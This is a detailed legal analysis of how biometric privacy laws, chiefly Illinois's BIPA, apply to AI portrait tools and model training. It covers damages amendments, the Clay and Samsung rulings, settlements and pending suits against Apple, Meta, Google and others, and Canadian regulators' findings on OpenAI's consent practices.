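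The dissenting judges thought a company could obtain a particular fingerprint only once, because later scans compare the finger with a print the company already has. They had a point about privacy, since Cothron lost little more of it with each later scan. The majority relied on the act's wording and on the need to give companies a reason to stop violating the act once they have started. But it added that damages appeared to be discretionary and invited the legislature to address the fear of ruinous awards.

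The 2024 amendment to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act that allowed electronic signatures also limited damages. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can recover damages at most once. The amendment took effect on 2 August 2024 but did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits already filed.

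In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), decided on 1 April, the Seventh Circuit ruled that the Illinois amendment applied to pending cases. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have received $7.5 million, but the ruling limited him to at most a single recovery for those scans. The court reasoned that Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to pending cases, and that the legislature had changed only what people could recover, not what companies had to do.

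The ruling was based on a prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state courts don't have to follow it. Several had already ruled the other way, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* adds that Illinois appeal courts had not yet addressed the issue, and that smaller claims may no longer involve enough money to qualify for federal court. Some older cases could therefore end up before state judges who disagree with *Clay*. The dispute hardly affects people who joined the Ghibli craze or later trends, because the amendment was already in force when they uploaded their photos.

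To see how much the change matters, suppose a million people in Illinois each upload 20 photos of themselves to a portrait app. The company negligently scans every face without a valid release, and a court awards the full $1,000 per violation.

- **One recovery per scan:** 1,000,000 people × 20 photos × $1,000 = $20 billion
- **One recovery per person:** 1,000,000 people × $1,000 = $1 billion

If the company had acted recklessly, the total would be $100 billion without the amendment and $5 billion with it. The amendment cuts the total by 95% in either case, and the reduction grows with the number of photos each person uploads. Users who upload a single selfie could recover the same amount under both rules.

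These are maximums, and a judge could award much less. But people might also recover more than once. The amendment sets separate limits for collecting a biometric identifier and for disclosing it to a particular recipient, so an app that sent its templates to an outside company might owe each user for both. The limits also apply only when a company repeats the same method of collection. Lawyers could argue that scanning a face for a portrait and scanning it to estimate the user's age are different methods.

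The Seventh Circuit thought the amendment left *Cothron*'s rule about when claims arise untouched, although the privacy lawyer Libbie Canter describes the amendment as having overturned that decision. *Cothron* began as a dispute over whether the plaintiff had sued too late. If the Seventh Circuit is right, someone whose first upload was too long ago to sue over may still have a claim based on a more recent one, though they could recover only once.

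Even if each person can recover only once, a popular service faces a serious risk. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) warns that damages can still be substantial when many people sue together. Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026) reports that a case against Apple could be worth up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

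Adding a proper consent screen late may not protect a company from a large lawsuit either. In one of the three cases decided in *Clay*, a judge later allowed a former employee of Universal Intermodal Services to sue on behalf of a group even though some members may have signed consent forms, as Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports. An app that introduced Ana's second screen halfway through a trend could similarly face a group claim over the earlier uploads.

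### Leaving out Illinois and Texas

Companies do not need to ask for consent to use a feature they don't offer. Google Photos lets people edit a picture by describing the change they want, such as removing a friend's sunglasses. Google says the software uses other pictures from the user's private face groups to make such edits accurate. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google confirmed this kind of editing was unavailable in Texas and Illinois but didn't give a reason. 9to5Google reports that face groups, which the editing tool depends on, were also unavailable there.

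The headline of PetaPixel's *Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal in Two States* (2025) overstates the law. Neither state bans editing photos or grouping them by face, and both generally allow a company to scan faces if it gets consent. Frank Fagan, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks Google withheld the feature there because of the limits on storing and sharing face geometry. He also speculates that Google might be training Gemini on the pictures people edit. Withholding the feature isn't evidence of this, and such training would conflict with the company's promise about personal data in Photos.

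A simpler explanation is that a consent screen would not solve the whole problem, because an album contains other people's faces and its owner can sign a release only for herself. Asking every friend and passer-by in a photo library would be impractical. Google had also agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that included the collection of face geometry, which gave it another reason to be careful.

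DIY Photography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked in Texas and Illinois* notes that people could still edit photos with text instructions in the Gemini app. Google may see less legal risk there because the app can work from the uploaded picture without using face groups, though the company has not said so. Oddly, someone in Chicago who wants a 1980s portrait cannot use the tool in Photos, where Google's promise about training applies, but can use a similar one in Gemini, where that promise does not apply.

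## What have American biometric lawsuits won, and do they reach generative AI?

American biometric lawsuits have cost technology companies billions of dollars, mostly over software that recognizes people in photos. Since 2023, people have also sued generative AI companies over making portraits and training models, but no court has yet ruled that either practice broke a biometric law.

### What the settlements won

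The table lists the best-known cases. The sums for Facebook and for Texas's case against Meta appear in Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over voice recordings. The $100 million figure for Google comes from Techlicious. Privacy World, a blog by lawyers who defend companies against such claims, covers Clearview's settlement and Google's settlement with Texas. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

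| Case | Alleged conduct | Did the software match faces? | Settlement | Payment per claimant | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, BIPA (2021) | Made face templates from uploaded photos to suggest tags | Yes | $650 million | About $400 | Face recognition off unless users turned it on; Facebook shut it down later in 2021 |
| Google Photos, BIPA (2022) | Made face templates to group photos | Yes | $100 million | About $95 | None confirmed |
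| TikTok, BIPA and other laws (2022) | Scanned faces in videos, among other data collection | No | $92 million | About $28, or $167 in Illinois | Promised not to collect biometrics without disclosing it |
| Snap, BIPA (2022) | Scanned faces to apply visual effects | No | $35 million | – | Consent notice for users in Illinois |
| Clearview AI, BIPA and other laws (2025) | Copied photos from the web to build a face search engine | Yes | 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million | Depends on what the stake fetches | None in this settlement |
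| Texas v. Meta, CUBI (2024) | Captured face geometry from uploaded photos and videos | Yes | $1.4 billion | None, since the state gets the money | Facebook had already stopped recognizing faces in photos |
| Texas v. Google, CUBI and other laws (2025) | Captured faces and voices, and tracked people's location | Partly | $1.375 billion | None, since the state gets the money | None required, according to Google |
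| Apple Photos, BIPA (pending) | Made face templates to group photos | Yes | None; class certified in June 2026 | – | – |

Six of the eight cases are at least partly about matching faces. The exceptions, TikTok and Snap, agreed to pay $127 million, about 3% of the roughly $3.7 billion in the table. The comparison is rough because Google's deal with Texas also covered location tracking and private browsing. Still, companies have paid far more for recognizing people than for adding effects to their faces, and an AI portrait is closer to an effect.

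None of the settlements set a legal precedent. Two Illinois residents sued Snap, alleging that its Lenses, which add effects to a picture, scanned their faces without a written release, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit claims Snapchat violates BIPA*. Snap paid to settle without a court deciding whether they were right.

Google settled even though it had won *Rivera* in federal court. Illinois state courts don't require the kind of injury that decided that case, and plaintiffs continued to pursue their claims there. By then, two law firms had brought five cases over Google Photos in three jurisdictions. Google accused them of shopping for a friendly court, according to Biometric Update.

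The companies changed their practices only modestly relative to the sums they paid. Snap's change is the most relevant to photo trends because it showed a notice to people who wanted to play with pictures of their faces, and they continued after seeing it. The biggest change to Clearview's business came from a separate 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, which barred the company from selling access to its database to most private businesses. Users received little money. Even Facebook's claimants, the best paid in the table, received less than half of the $1,000 that BIPA sets for a negligent violation.

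Texas's case against Meta was partly about training. The state sued in February 2022, soon after the Illinois settlement, accusing Meta of deceptive practices as well as illegal collection (Vanian, 2022, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the 'most intimate data'*). It alleged that Meta had captured faces from users' uploads to train and improve its facial recognition (Digital Watch, *Texas attorney general sues Meta over biometric data collection*). Meta has therefore paid $1.4 billion in a dispute partly over training on users' faces. But that training produced a system for recognizing people, and Texas has since exempted most AI development without that purpose.

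### The Apple Photos class

The largest pending case concerns the iPhone Photos app, which groups pictures by the people in them. It began in 2020 as *Hazlitt v. Apple*, in which Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois held that software able to identify people could fall under BIPA even if Apple didn't use it that way. On 5 June 2026 she certified three classes of iPhone users, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reported. Certification lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, here perhaps 6.5 million people, who could claim $6.5 billion even at $1,000 each.

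Apple had argued that every user's case was different because people label their albums differently. Rosenstengel disagreed because the app scans everyone's photos for faces the same way. She also noted that Apple knows its account holders' names and email addresses. She can therefore decide for the whole class whether Apple could identify users from their faceprints (the plaintiffs' word for face templates), according to a news report carried by the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9.

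On 30 July, the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal. No court has yet decided whether Apple broke the law. Both sides had asked Rosenstengel to rule in their favour without a trial, but she had not done so when she certified the classes. Young reports that Apple says the numbers it computes cannot recreate a face and have no built-in link to a name, and that it cannot access them. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Andrew Schlichter, says Apple stored faceprints, including children's, on its cloud servers without telling anyone.

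A ruling against Apple would not settle whether redrawing a face counts as scanning it, because its Photos app is meant to match faces. But the point about accounts would also apply to OpenAI and Google, which know the names of many people who upload selfies.

### Cartoon kittens in Messenger

*Hartman v. Meta*, filed in 2023, is the closest to a photo trend among the older kinds of lawsuit. According to Cities 92.9, users of Messenger and Messenger Kids chose filters that gave them masks or made them look like kittens and unicorns. They allege that Meta scanned their faces to fit the filters without giving notice or getting permission. Meta says it neither stored biometric data nor used it to identify people.

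Rosenstengel, who is also hearing this case, refused to dismiss it in September 2024. She found it plausible that Meta could connect the scans with the names on users' accounts, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The plaintiffs say Meta disabled the filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022, MLex reports.

If a filter that adds whiskers can violate BIPA, so can an AI portrait tool that scans the face. A live filter has to keep finding the eyes and mouth to hold the whiskers in place, but an image generator may be able to redraw a face without a separate step that measures it. That would give its maker a defence that Meta would struggle to use for a live filter.

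### Two users who asked a chatbot for a better picture

Legal Newsline's *Google Gemini face scans violate IL biometrics law* describes a lawsuit over a use of AI that closely resembles a photo trend. In late 2025, John Adams of Illinois uploaded a close-up of his face to Gemini and asked for a professional profile picture with a suit and tidier hair. Gemini produced many edited photos.

Adams has sued Google in a Cook County court on behalf of potentially thousands of other Illinois users. He alleges that Gemini scanned his face to make the edits, and that Google did not get his written consent or explain how it would collect, store, use and eventually destroy the scan. Google had not responded in court when the report carried by Cities 92.9 came out.

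In October 2026 Cesar Padilla brought a similar claim over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. He says he uploaded selfies and asked for images, including a professional headshot, and that Grok collected and kept faceprints without his written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports that his case is a proposed class action in federal court in Illinois. Neither case has produced a reported ruling on the face scans.

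Someone in Chicago who asked for a 1980s portrait could make almost the same complaint as Adams or Padilla. But a good likeness would not by itself prove that the software had scanned a face.

### Lawsuits over training

The first of these cases arose from a photo trend. On 15 February 2023, a few months after Lensa's painted avatars became popular, several Illinois users sued the app's maker, Prisma Labs, in a federal court in California, The Fashion Law reported. They alleged that Prisma extracted the geometry of their faces from their selfies and used it to train the model that produced the avatars. They also alleged that Prisma sent the data to outside cloud servers without their consent and profited from using it to improve the app.

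The plaintiffs relied heavily on the wording of Lensa's privacy policy. According to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, they said the policy referred to "face data" but never used the words "biometric" or "facial geometry". Prisma said it deleted the data within 24 hours of making the avatars. Knowing Machines calls that claim spurious because models can memorize their training data. Calling it spurious goes too far, because Prisma could have deleted every selfie and template on time and still left some trace of them in a model. BIPA's deadline for destroying a template clearly applies to a stored list of numbers, but whether it applies to a trace in a model is unsettled.

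The court did not rule on that question. In August 2023 it sent the dispute to arbitration, a private process that Lensa's terms required, and no decision on the biometric claims has appeared since.

In *P.M. v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2023, users sued over the data OpenAI collected when they entered content into ChatGPT. Some of the plaintiffs, from Illinois, also alleged that the company had taken photos of faces from the internet and used their geometry to train DALL-E, its image generator at the time. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2023, as The Verge's *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed* reported. They kept the right to refile, and no judge ruled on the face photos. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* still described the case in February 2025 as one that might force OpenAI to reveal its training data.

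On 4 September 2026, as the 1980s trend was starting, two fathers, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, and their children brought a more ambitious case against Meta. They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, an unreleased face recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train the image models Emu and Muse Image. They also allege that Meta can extract and store biometric information when someone submits a photo with a prompt to one of its generative models. That last claim would cover photo trends, and their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), describe classes that include people whose pictures reached Meta this way.

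The plaintiffs' claim about NameTag is familiar, because courts have dealt with recognition systems for a decade. They also make a newer claim about image models, which is that training on faces left identity-related information inside the models, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). To accept this, a judge would have to find that billions of numbers, shaped by a vast number of pictures, contain a scan of one particular child's face. Models do sometimes memorize pictures, which gives the claim some support.

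In a statement to Wired, repeated in A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, Meta called the lawsuit "without merit" and said it had been open about how it uses people's information to build AI. In November it asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what appears to be the same case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports two of Meta's arguments, that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos and that BIPA exempts it because it has a financial services subsidiary.

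Journalists and voice actors are making the same argument about their voices. In May 2026, they filed proposed class actions against Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the speech company ElevenLabs over the training of AI models, according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster, and six others allege that Meta extracted voiceprints from their recordings and that these are now part of its speech models. They want the court to make Meta destroy the models or retrain them without the voices.

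The voice cases avoid one difficulty because BIPA, which lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, explicitly excludes photographs but not recordings. The plaintiffs still have to show that training a model involves making voiceprints. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to rule for Meta in an older case over Facebook users' voices, because it was still in dispute whether the company had obtained one woman's recordings in a way that could identify her.

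### Proving that a scan took place

Only the company can see what its software does with a face. Adams knows that Gemini processed his photo because it returned an image of him in a suit. He doesn't know whether it made anything like a face template, and after *Martell* and *Zellmer* he may also have to show that whatever it made could identify somebody. Alvarez may also be unable to show that Meta trained on his son's pictures at all.

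Google has used this gap in its defence before. *Vance v. Google* concerns face photos that IBM collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr for research and that Google later obtained. In a May 2024 motion, Google (2024) argued that the plaintiffs had given no basis for inferring that their data had improved its products. Judge Beth Labson Freeman did not seem convinced. Courthouse News reported that she told Google's lawyers at a hearing, "I fear that the case will go forward," though she had not yet made a formal ruling.

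A July 2026 decision is less encouraging for plaintiffs. In *Thele v. Google*, people complained that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail and other services by default. According to Inside Class Actions, a federal court in California held that they had to allege what the tool did with their data, not just what it could do. The case did not involve biometrics, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a claim that an image model could have computed a template.

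Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. In the Apple case, six years of litigation have produced evidence of how the Photos app scans faces. No lawsuit over AI portraits has come close to that point, so the basic technical question remains open.

### Terms that move the dispute elsewhere

Arbitration stopped the Lensa case before anyone examined the app. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, and hearings and results usually stay private. Arbitration clauses normally also bar users from suing as a group, and few people would pursue $1,000 alone against a company with a large legal department. A user who never meaningfully consented to a face scan may still have given up the right to sue over it by accepting the app's terms without reading them.

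The frontier model providers differ on arbitration. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required most American consumers to arbitrate disputes unless they opted out within 30 days. That may be one reason the recent suits over edited portraits name Google, Meta and SpaceXAI rather than OpenAI, even though ChatGPT has been at the centre of more trends.

Lawyers have found a way to make arbitration expensive for companies too. In a mass arbitration, they file thousands of nearly identical individual claims, and the company has to pay fees on each one. Privacy World says the fees often run into millions of dollars and that BIPA claims became a regular part of mass arbitration in 2025. Its complaint that companies are pressured to settle even flawed claims is fair, though it comes from a firm that defends companies, and the companies wrote the clauses that keep their users from suing together.

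Terms can also specify which state's law applies. In *Hartman*, Meta argued that users had accepted California law and so could not rely on BIPA. Rosenstengel rejected this in February 2026 because enforcing the clause would mean "the negation of a critical statutory privacy right", as MLex's *Meta loses US summary judgment ruling in Messenger and Messenger Kids case* (2026) reports. By late May she had allowed Meta to ask the Seventh Circuit whether courts must consider Illinois's public policy before enforcing such a clause. Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026) quotes her question. If the appeal judges take the case and answer no, a company based in California could avoid BIPA by specifying California law in its terms.

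Other judges may be more receptive to such clauses. In September 2026 a federal judge in California said Meta's terms would be "controlling" in another suit over Facebook users' voiceprints, according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*.

### A server outside Illinois and a bank in the family

BIPA doesn't apply to events that take place mainly outside Illinois, and AI companies rarely keep their servers there. Microsoft and Amazon, which had also obtained the IBM collection, won on this ground in 2022 because almost everything they did with the photos happened in other states. In its own case, Google made the related argument that although the photographers uploaded their pictures to Flickr from Illinois, BIPA does not restrict taking, uploading or storing a photo, Biometric Update reports. Clearview similarly argued that it had gathered its photos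 and built its database in New York. The judge thought this depended too heavily on the facts to end the case early, since Clearview also had hundreds of customers in Illinois, according to Inside Privacy.

Users who receive a portrait have a better answer than the Flickr photographers had. If Ana uploads her selfie in Chicago and receives the portrait there a minute later, the company has dealt with her directly in Illinois, wherever the computing took place. Her case would be weaker if she complained about training, which might happen months later in another state and would send nothing back to her.

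Meta's argument about its subsidiary could affect many cases beyond this lawsuit. BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, along with their affiliates. Legislators presumably wanted to spare banks from two sets of privacy rules. But if the exemption covers everything an affiliate does, any AI company could exempt its image generator from BIPA by running a payments business.

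Courts have not settled how far the exemption goes. According to Dorsey & Whitney, the first court to consider it, in 2020, declined to decide at an early stage that a company running a fingerprint system for employers was a financial institution. Another court later exempted Nuance, whose software checks callers' voices for a financial adviser, reasoning that confirming people's identity is a financial activity. An appeal was before the Seventh Circuit at the end of 2025.

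### Control after *G.T. v. Samsung*

On 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit gave companies a defence that depends on where face data is stored. Samsung's Gallery app scans each new picture on a phone or tablet, makes a template of every face it finds and groups the matching photos. Users, who said they could not switch this off, sued Samsung for failing to publish a retention schedule, give notice or get a release, but they lost the case.

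The opinion in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, published on FindLaw, depends on the meaning of a few terms in BIPA. A company needs a retention schedule if it is "in possession of" biometrics, and it needs a release before it can "collect", "capture" or "otherwise obtain" them. BIPA doesn't define these terms, so the judges looked at dictionaries and earlier Illinois decisions. They concluded that each term requires the company to have some degree of control over the data.

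Courts had disagreed about what counts as control. In an early ruling in the Apple Photos case, Rosenstengel thought it was enough that users couldn't delete the faceprints or turn the feature off. A Chicago judge took the opposite view in a case about face scanning in Windows, reasoning that controlling the software did not give Microsoft control over the scans people made with it. An Illinois appeal court had ruled much the same way on the fingerprint and face locks on Apple's phones. The Seventh Circuit sided with the Chicago judge and the appeal court.

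The Samsung users' allegations were therefore insufficient. They had not alleged that the templates left their devices or that Samsung could access, change or use them. They argued that because people had been able to back up photos to Samsung's cloud, the templates had probably been uploaded too. The judges said that the photo backups did not imply this. They acknowledged that companies know far more than their customers about how their products work, but said the plaintiffs still had to present a plausible case.

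This ruling probably wouldn't help an AI company against Ana, because the company seems to have control by the standard the judges applied to Samsung. It receives her selfie, runs the model on its own servers and holds whatever numbers result. It can copy or use those numbers even if it normally deletes them within seconds. The company could compare Ana to the artist with the camera lucida, since she chose the photo, typed the prompt and used its tool for her own purposes, but the comparison fails because the maker of a camera lucida never receives the drawings.

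The judges did write that Samsung's conduct was far from what BIPA is mainly about, and gave fingerprint checks by employers and an amusement park as typical cases. AI companies will probably quote this passage, because their users also upload pictures voluntarily. But the passage concerns templates "parked within the confines of the user's own personal device". Voluntary use also doesn't separate AI apps from the typical cases, since Alexander Rosenbach put his thumb on the amusement park's scanner voluntarily.

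The ruling may help AI companies more with proof. If a stored photo doesn't suggest that a template is stored with it, then a selfie in a chat history doesn't either. Ana has a partial answer. The model must turn her photo into numbers before it can redraw her, and it does this on the company's servers, so she would not have to guess that data had left her phone. She would still have to show that the numbers were a scan of her face geometry, which is the same difficulty Adams faces.

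A company could also store face data on its servers in a form it cannot read. Apple says it cannot access the numbers that Photos computes. Rosenstengel has found enough evidence that Apple automatically uploaded faceprints to its iCloud servers for the claims to proceed as a class action. This evidence became more important when the Seventh Circuit, eight days after refusing Apple's appeal, rejected the idea that control over the app is enough. The Apple case may be the first to decide whether a company controls data that it holds but cannot open.

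If the answer is no, AI companies would have a good legal reason to make portraits on users' own phones or on servers the companies cannot inspect. This would benefit even users who had never seen a consent screen, because the companies could not read their pictures and so could not train on them.

### Should someone who asked for the edit be able to sue?

Adams wanted Gemini to work on his face, and critics of BIPA think it absurd that Google should owe him money for it. According to an openly sceptical report on his case carried by Cities 92.9, no BIPA lawsuit has established any real harm from a scan, and the biggest winners have typically been the lawyers. Companies without a quick defence settle rather than risk a jury trial. Lawyers typically take about a third of a settlement, according to the station's report on the Apple case.

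The lawyers' fees are large, though not always a third of the settlement. In the Facebook case, the judge awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15%. Each claimant received only about $400, but hardly any of them would have sued Facebook by themselves. The point about harm is weaker than it sounds, because the Illinois Supreme Court does not require plaintiffs to prove harm, so they have little reason to try.

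The law professor Eric Goldman makes a broader criticism in *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law*, suggesting that Illinois regulated biometrics before anybody knew how people would use them. He thinks BIPA now hinders useful services, including tools that block known images of child abuse and scans that estimate a user's age. Portrait tools are less important than either, but millions of people enjoy them, and a company that fears a billion-dollar claim may withhold them from Illinois.

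Companies do seem to react this way. Marin and the other plaintiffs in the voice case say that Illinois and Texas are the only places where Meta withheld an AI feature that translates the speech in people's videos. They treat this as proof that Meta knew what the law required and chose not to ask for consent. Goldman could cite it as proof that the law deprives people of useful tools. Both readings may be right, but either way Meta gave people in Illinois no choice about their voices.

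The reply to the critics is that Adams asked only for a picture of himself in a suit. If Google also made and kept a template of his face, BIPA required it to tell him beforehand. The duty to give notice does not depend on harm, since its purpose is to let people refuse before anything can go wrong. It is also easy to fulfil. Two sentences and a button would have been enough, and Snap added a notice for Illinois without giving up its filters.

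Adams would probably have tapped "I agree" if asked, so the missing notice probably did him no harm. Critics can fairly use this to argue against paying him $5,000, but it is a poor argument against requiring notice, which also protects the minority who would have refused. Many of BizChat's users said no when the tool asked them plainly. Illinois has already responded to the concern about excessive damages by limiting each person to a single recovery for repeated scans, and it kept the notice requirement.

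The critics would have a stronger case if Gemini turned out never to measure anyone's face geometry. Google would then have had no scan to disclose, and a notice describing one would have misled people. Adams would also have no claim under BIPA, because the act excludes the photo itself.

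## How do privacy laws outside the United States judge the same click?

Privacy laws in Canada, Europe, India and Brazil cover the selfie itself, so users there don't have to prove that software measured their faces. The dispute is about whether a company may train on the photo without asking first. Regulators and courts have mostly allowed this if the company informs people and lets them opt out, but Quebec's regulator says training should be off until the user turns it on. India's rules on consent are not yet in force.

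### Canada's investigation of OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. By then, OpenAI had retired both models the regulators examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scassa (2026) remarks on the wait of almost three years in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*.

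The full findings are in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Investigators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems. They therefore relied on OpenAI's own statements for some important facts, including that it trained on only a small subset of users' chats.

All four offices accepted that developing a chatbot is an appropriate purpose and that training on some chats was necessary and proportionate, but they objected to how OpenAI obtained users' permission. They also considered OpenAI's scraping of text from the web far too broad.

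OpenAI argued that it had implied consent because people chose to type things into ChatGPT and could read about training in its notices and policies. One notice read, "Don't share sensitive info. Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models." In the investigators' tests, ChatGPT showed this notice once, when a user created an account. People who used the website without an account saw it only after getting an answer to their first prompt, which was too late if that prompt included a selfie.

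Guidelines shared by the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices generally require a company to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The three offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. Its filter removed certain identifiers from chats but left in opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health or sexuality. Many early users also had little idea that a company might train on their conversations or have people review them.

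OpenAI told the offices that, by October 2023, a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The offices gave several reasons to doubt that this meant people didn't mind the training. People who don't know about it have no reason to look for an opt-out. Until April 2024, users who opted out in their settings also lost their chat history, which the offices called a deceptive design. For a time, people who used ChatGPT's mobile website without an account didn't have the setting, and OpenAI fixed this only in November 2025.

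The federal office nevertheless accepts that OpenAI may rely on implied consent when it trains later models on chats. It gave two main reasons. First, OpenAI has built a better filter, which found 98–99% of the personal information in a standard test after some training on similar examples. Second, more people now use generative AI and probably understand the basics of how companies train it.

The first reason is much weaker for selfies. The report describes a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers in text, but does not mention masking faces.

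The second reason is plausible, but the office gave no figures for what users now understand, and more than half of Grosse and Ebert's respondents in 2024 did not know about training. It is also uncomfortable to let a company rely on expectations it helped create by training without valid consent. The office could reply that expectations change and the law has to take account of this. For example, few people today are surprised that search engines index public web pages.

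British Columbia and Alberta have stricter wording. In British Columbia, a company can treat someone as having consented if they volunteer information for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable person. When someone uploads a selfie and asks for a portrait, making the portrait is an obvious purpose, but training an AI model is not. The company can also treat them as having consented if it gives them an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to decline, and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is. OpenAI might try to meet this second test with its sign-up notice and opt-out. Neither province ruled on whether OpenAI's newer practices for chats are good enough.

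| Office | Training early models on chats | Training later models on chats | Overall finding on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Needed express consent | Implied consent may be enough | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Needed express consent | No finding | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Needed express consent | No finding | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Account holders adequately informed, but training should have been off by default | Should be off by default | Unresolved |

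The two western provinces left the matter unresolved because of the scraped data. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *OpenAI Investigation Report of Findings* calls the province's privacy act "fundamentally incompatible with how large language models work". OpenAI could follow every recommendation and still break the law, so the commissioner has asked the provincial government to reform the act. This problem hardly arises with photo trends, because OpenAI can easily ask for consent from someone who is uploading a selfie, which it cannot do with everyone who ever posted on a forum.

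The offices did not examine image generation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) says that the findings are still relevant to it, but the full report says only that they may be, if OpenAI develops its image models in a similar way. The full report's wording is easier to defend because the technical evidence was about text. However, the full report counts uploaded images among the user interactions that OpenAI collects, and its reasoning about notices and defaults doesn't depend on what the user uploads.

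### Why Quebec objected to the default

Quebec's regulator initially concluded that people with a ChatGPT account had not been told clearly enough about training. It reversed that view after OpenAI pointed to an additional pop-up that appeared at sign-up and linked to a fuller explanation. The regulator found that users without an account had not been properly informed, because their notice appeared after the first prompt.

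The other three offices thought a one-time notice was not enough. The offices disagreed partly because they apply different laws. Under Quebec's law, the question is whether the company gave people the required information in clear language, whereas the other offices also considered what users would reasonably expect. The second approach is closer to meaningful consent, since a person who clicked past a pop-up two years ago may not know about training when they upload a selfie.

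Since September 2023, Quebec, unlike the others, has required companies that offer the public a technological service with privacy settings to set them to the highest level of confidentiality by default. ChatGPT's training switch was on by default.

OpenAI argued that confidentiality is about who can see information, not what a company does with it internally. This argument has some force because the minister responsible for the bill had described privacy settings as mainly about sharing data. The regulator replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", that the English version of the law uses the broader term "privacy settings", and that a trained model can sometimes reveal one user's information to another.

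OpenAI also argued that users had actively chosen training by clicking "Continue" and accepting its policies. The regulator seems right to answer that clicking "Continue" only settles whether someone uses ChatGPT at all, while the legislature wanted people to have a separate choice about less private settings.

The regulator recommended that OpenAI leave training off until users turn it on. It has not ordered this, but may do so later. If OpenAI complied and Ana joined a photo trend in Montreal, OpenAI would not train on her photos unless she turned training on.

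### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI disagreed with the findings but agreed to some changes, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists with their deadlines. By early August 2026, OpenAI was to tell people without an account about training before their first prompt. If it met that deadline, people who tried the 1980s trend without an account a month later saw the notice in time. By early November, it was to make exported data easier to read and confirm that it had strong protections for old training data. It must also send the offices quarterly progress reports.

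None of these promises changes the default. The offices had also recommended a permanent, conspicuous warning in ChatGPT about sharing sensitive information. OpenAI instead promised a blog post for Canadians that explains training and advises them not to share such information. According to paNOW, a Canadian news site, the company said it had published the post "following a collaborative process with the commissioners". The post is a poor substitute for an on-screen warning because someone hurrying to join a trend is unlikely to look for it.

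OpenAI also told the offices during the investigation that it stores chats used for training for up to three years, after filtering them and separating them from users' accounts. Its public policy is less specific about how long it keeps training data. The offices found that OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before finishing a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information. It has since adopted one.

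When OpenAI no longer needs a dataset for training, the company may keep the data in a restricted archive to check past research. The federal office accepted this for lawfully collected data, provided the company regularly reviews whether it still needs each dataset. Quebec's regulator did not, because OpenAI had never specifically told users about the archive. It recommended that OpenAI either tell them, or destroy or anonymize the data once it has served its original purpose.

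### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR's definition of consent is close to the four-part test for meaningful consent. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and a person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A court judging whether consent was free has to consider whether the company made a service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need.

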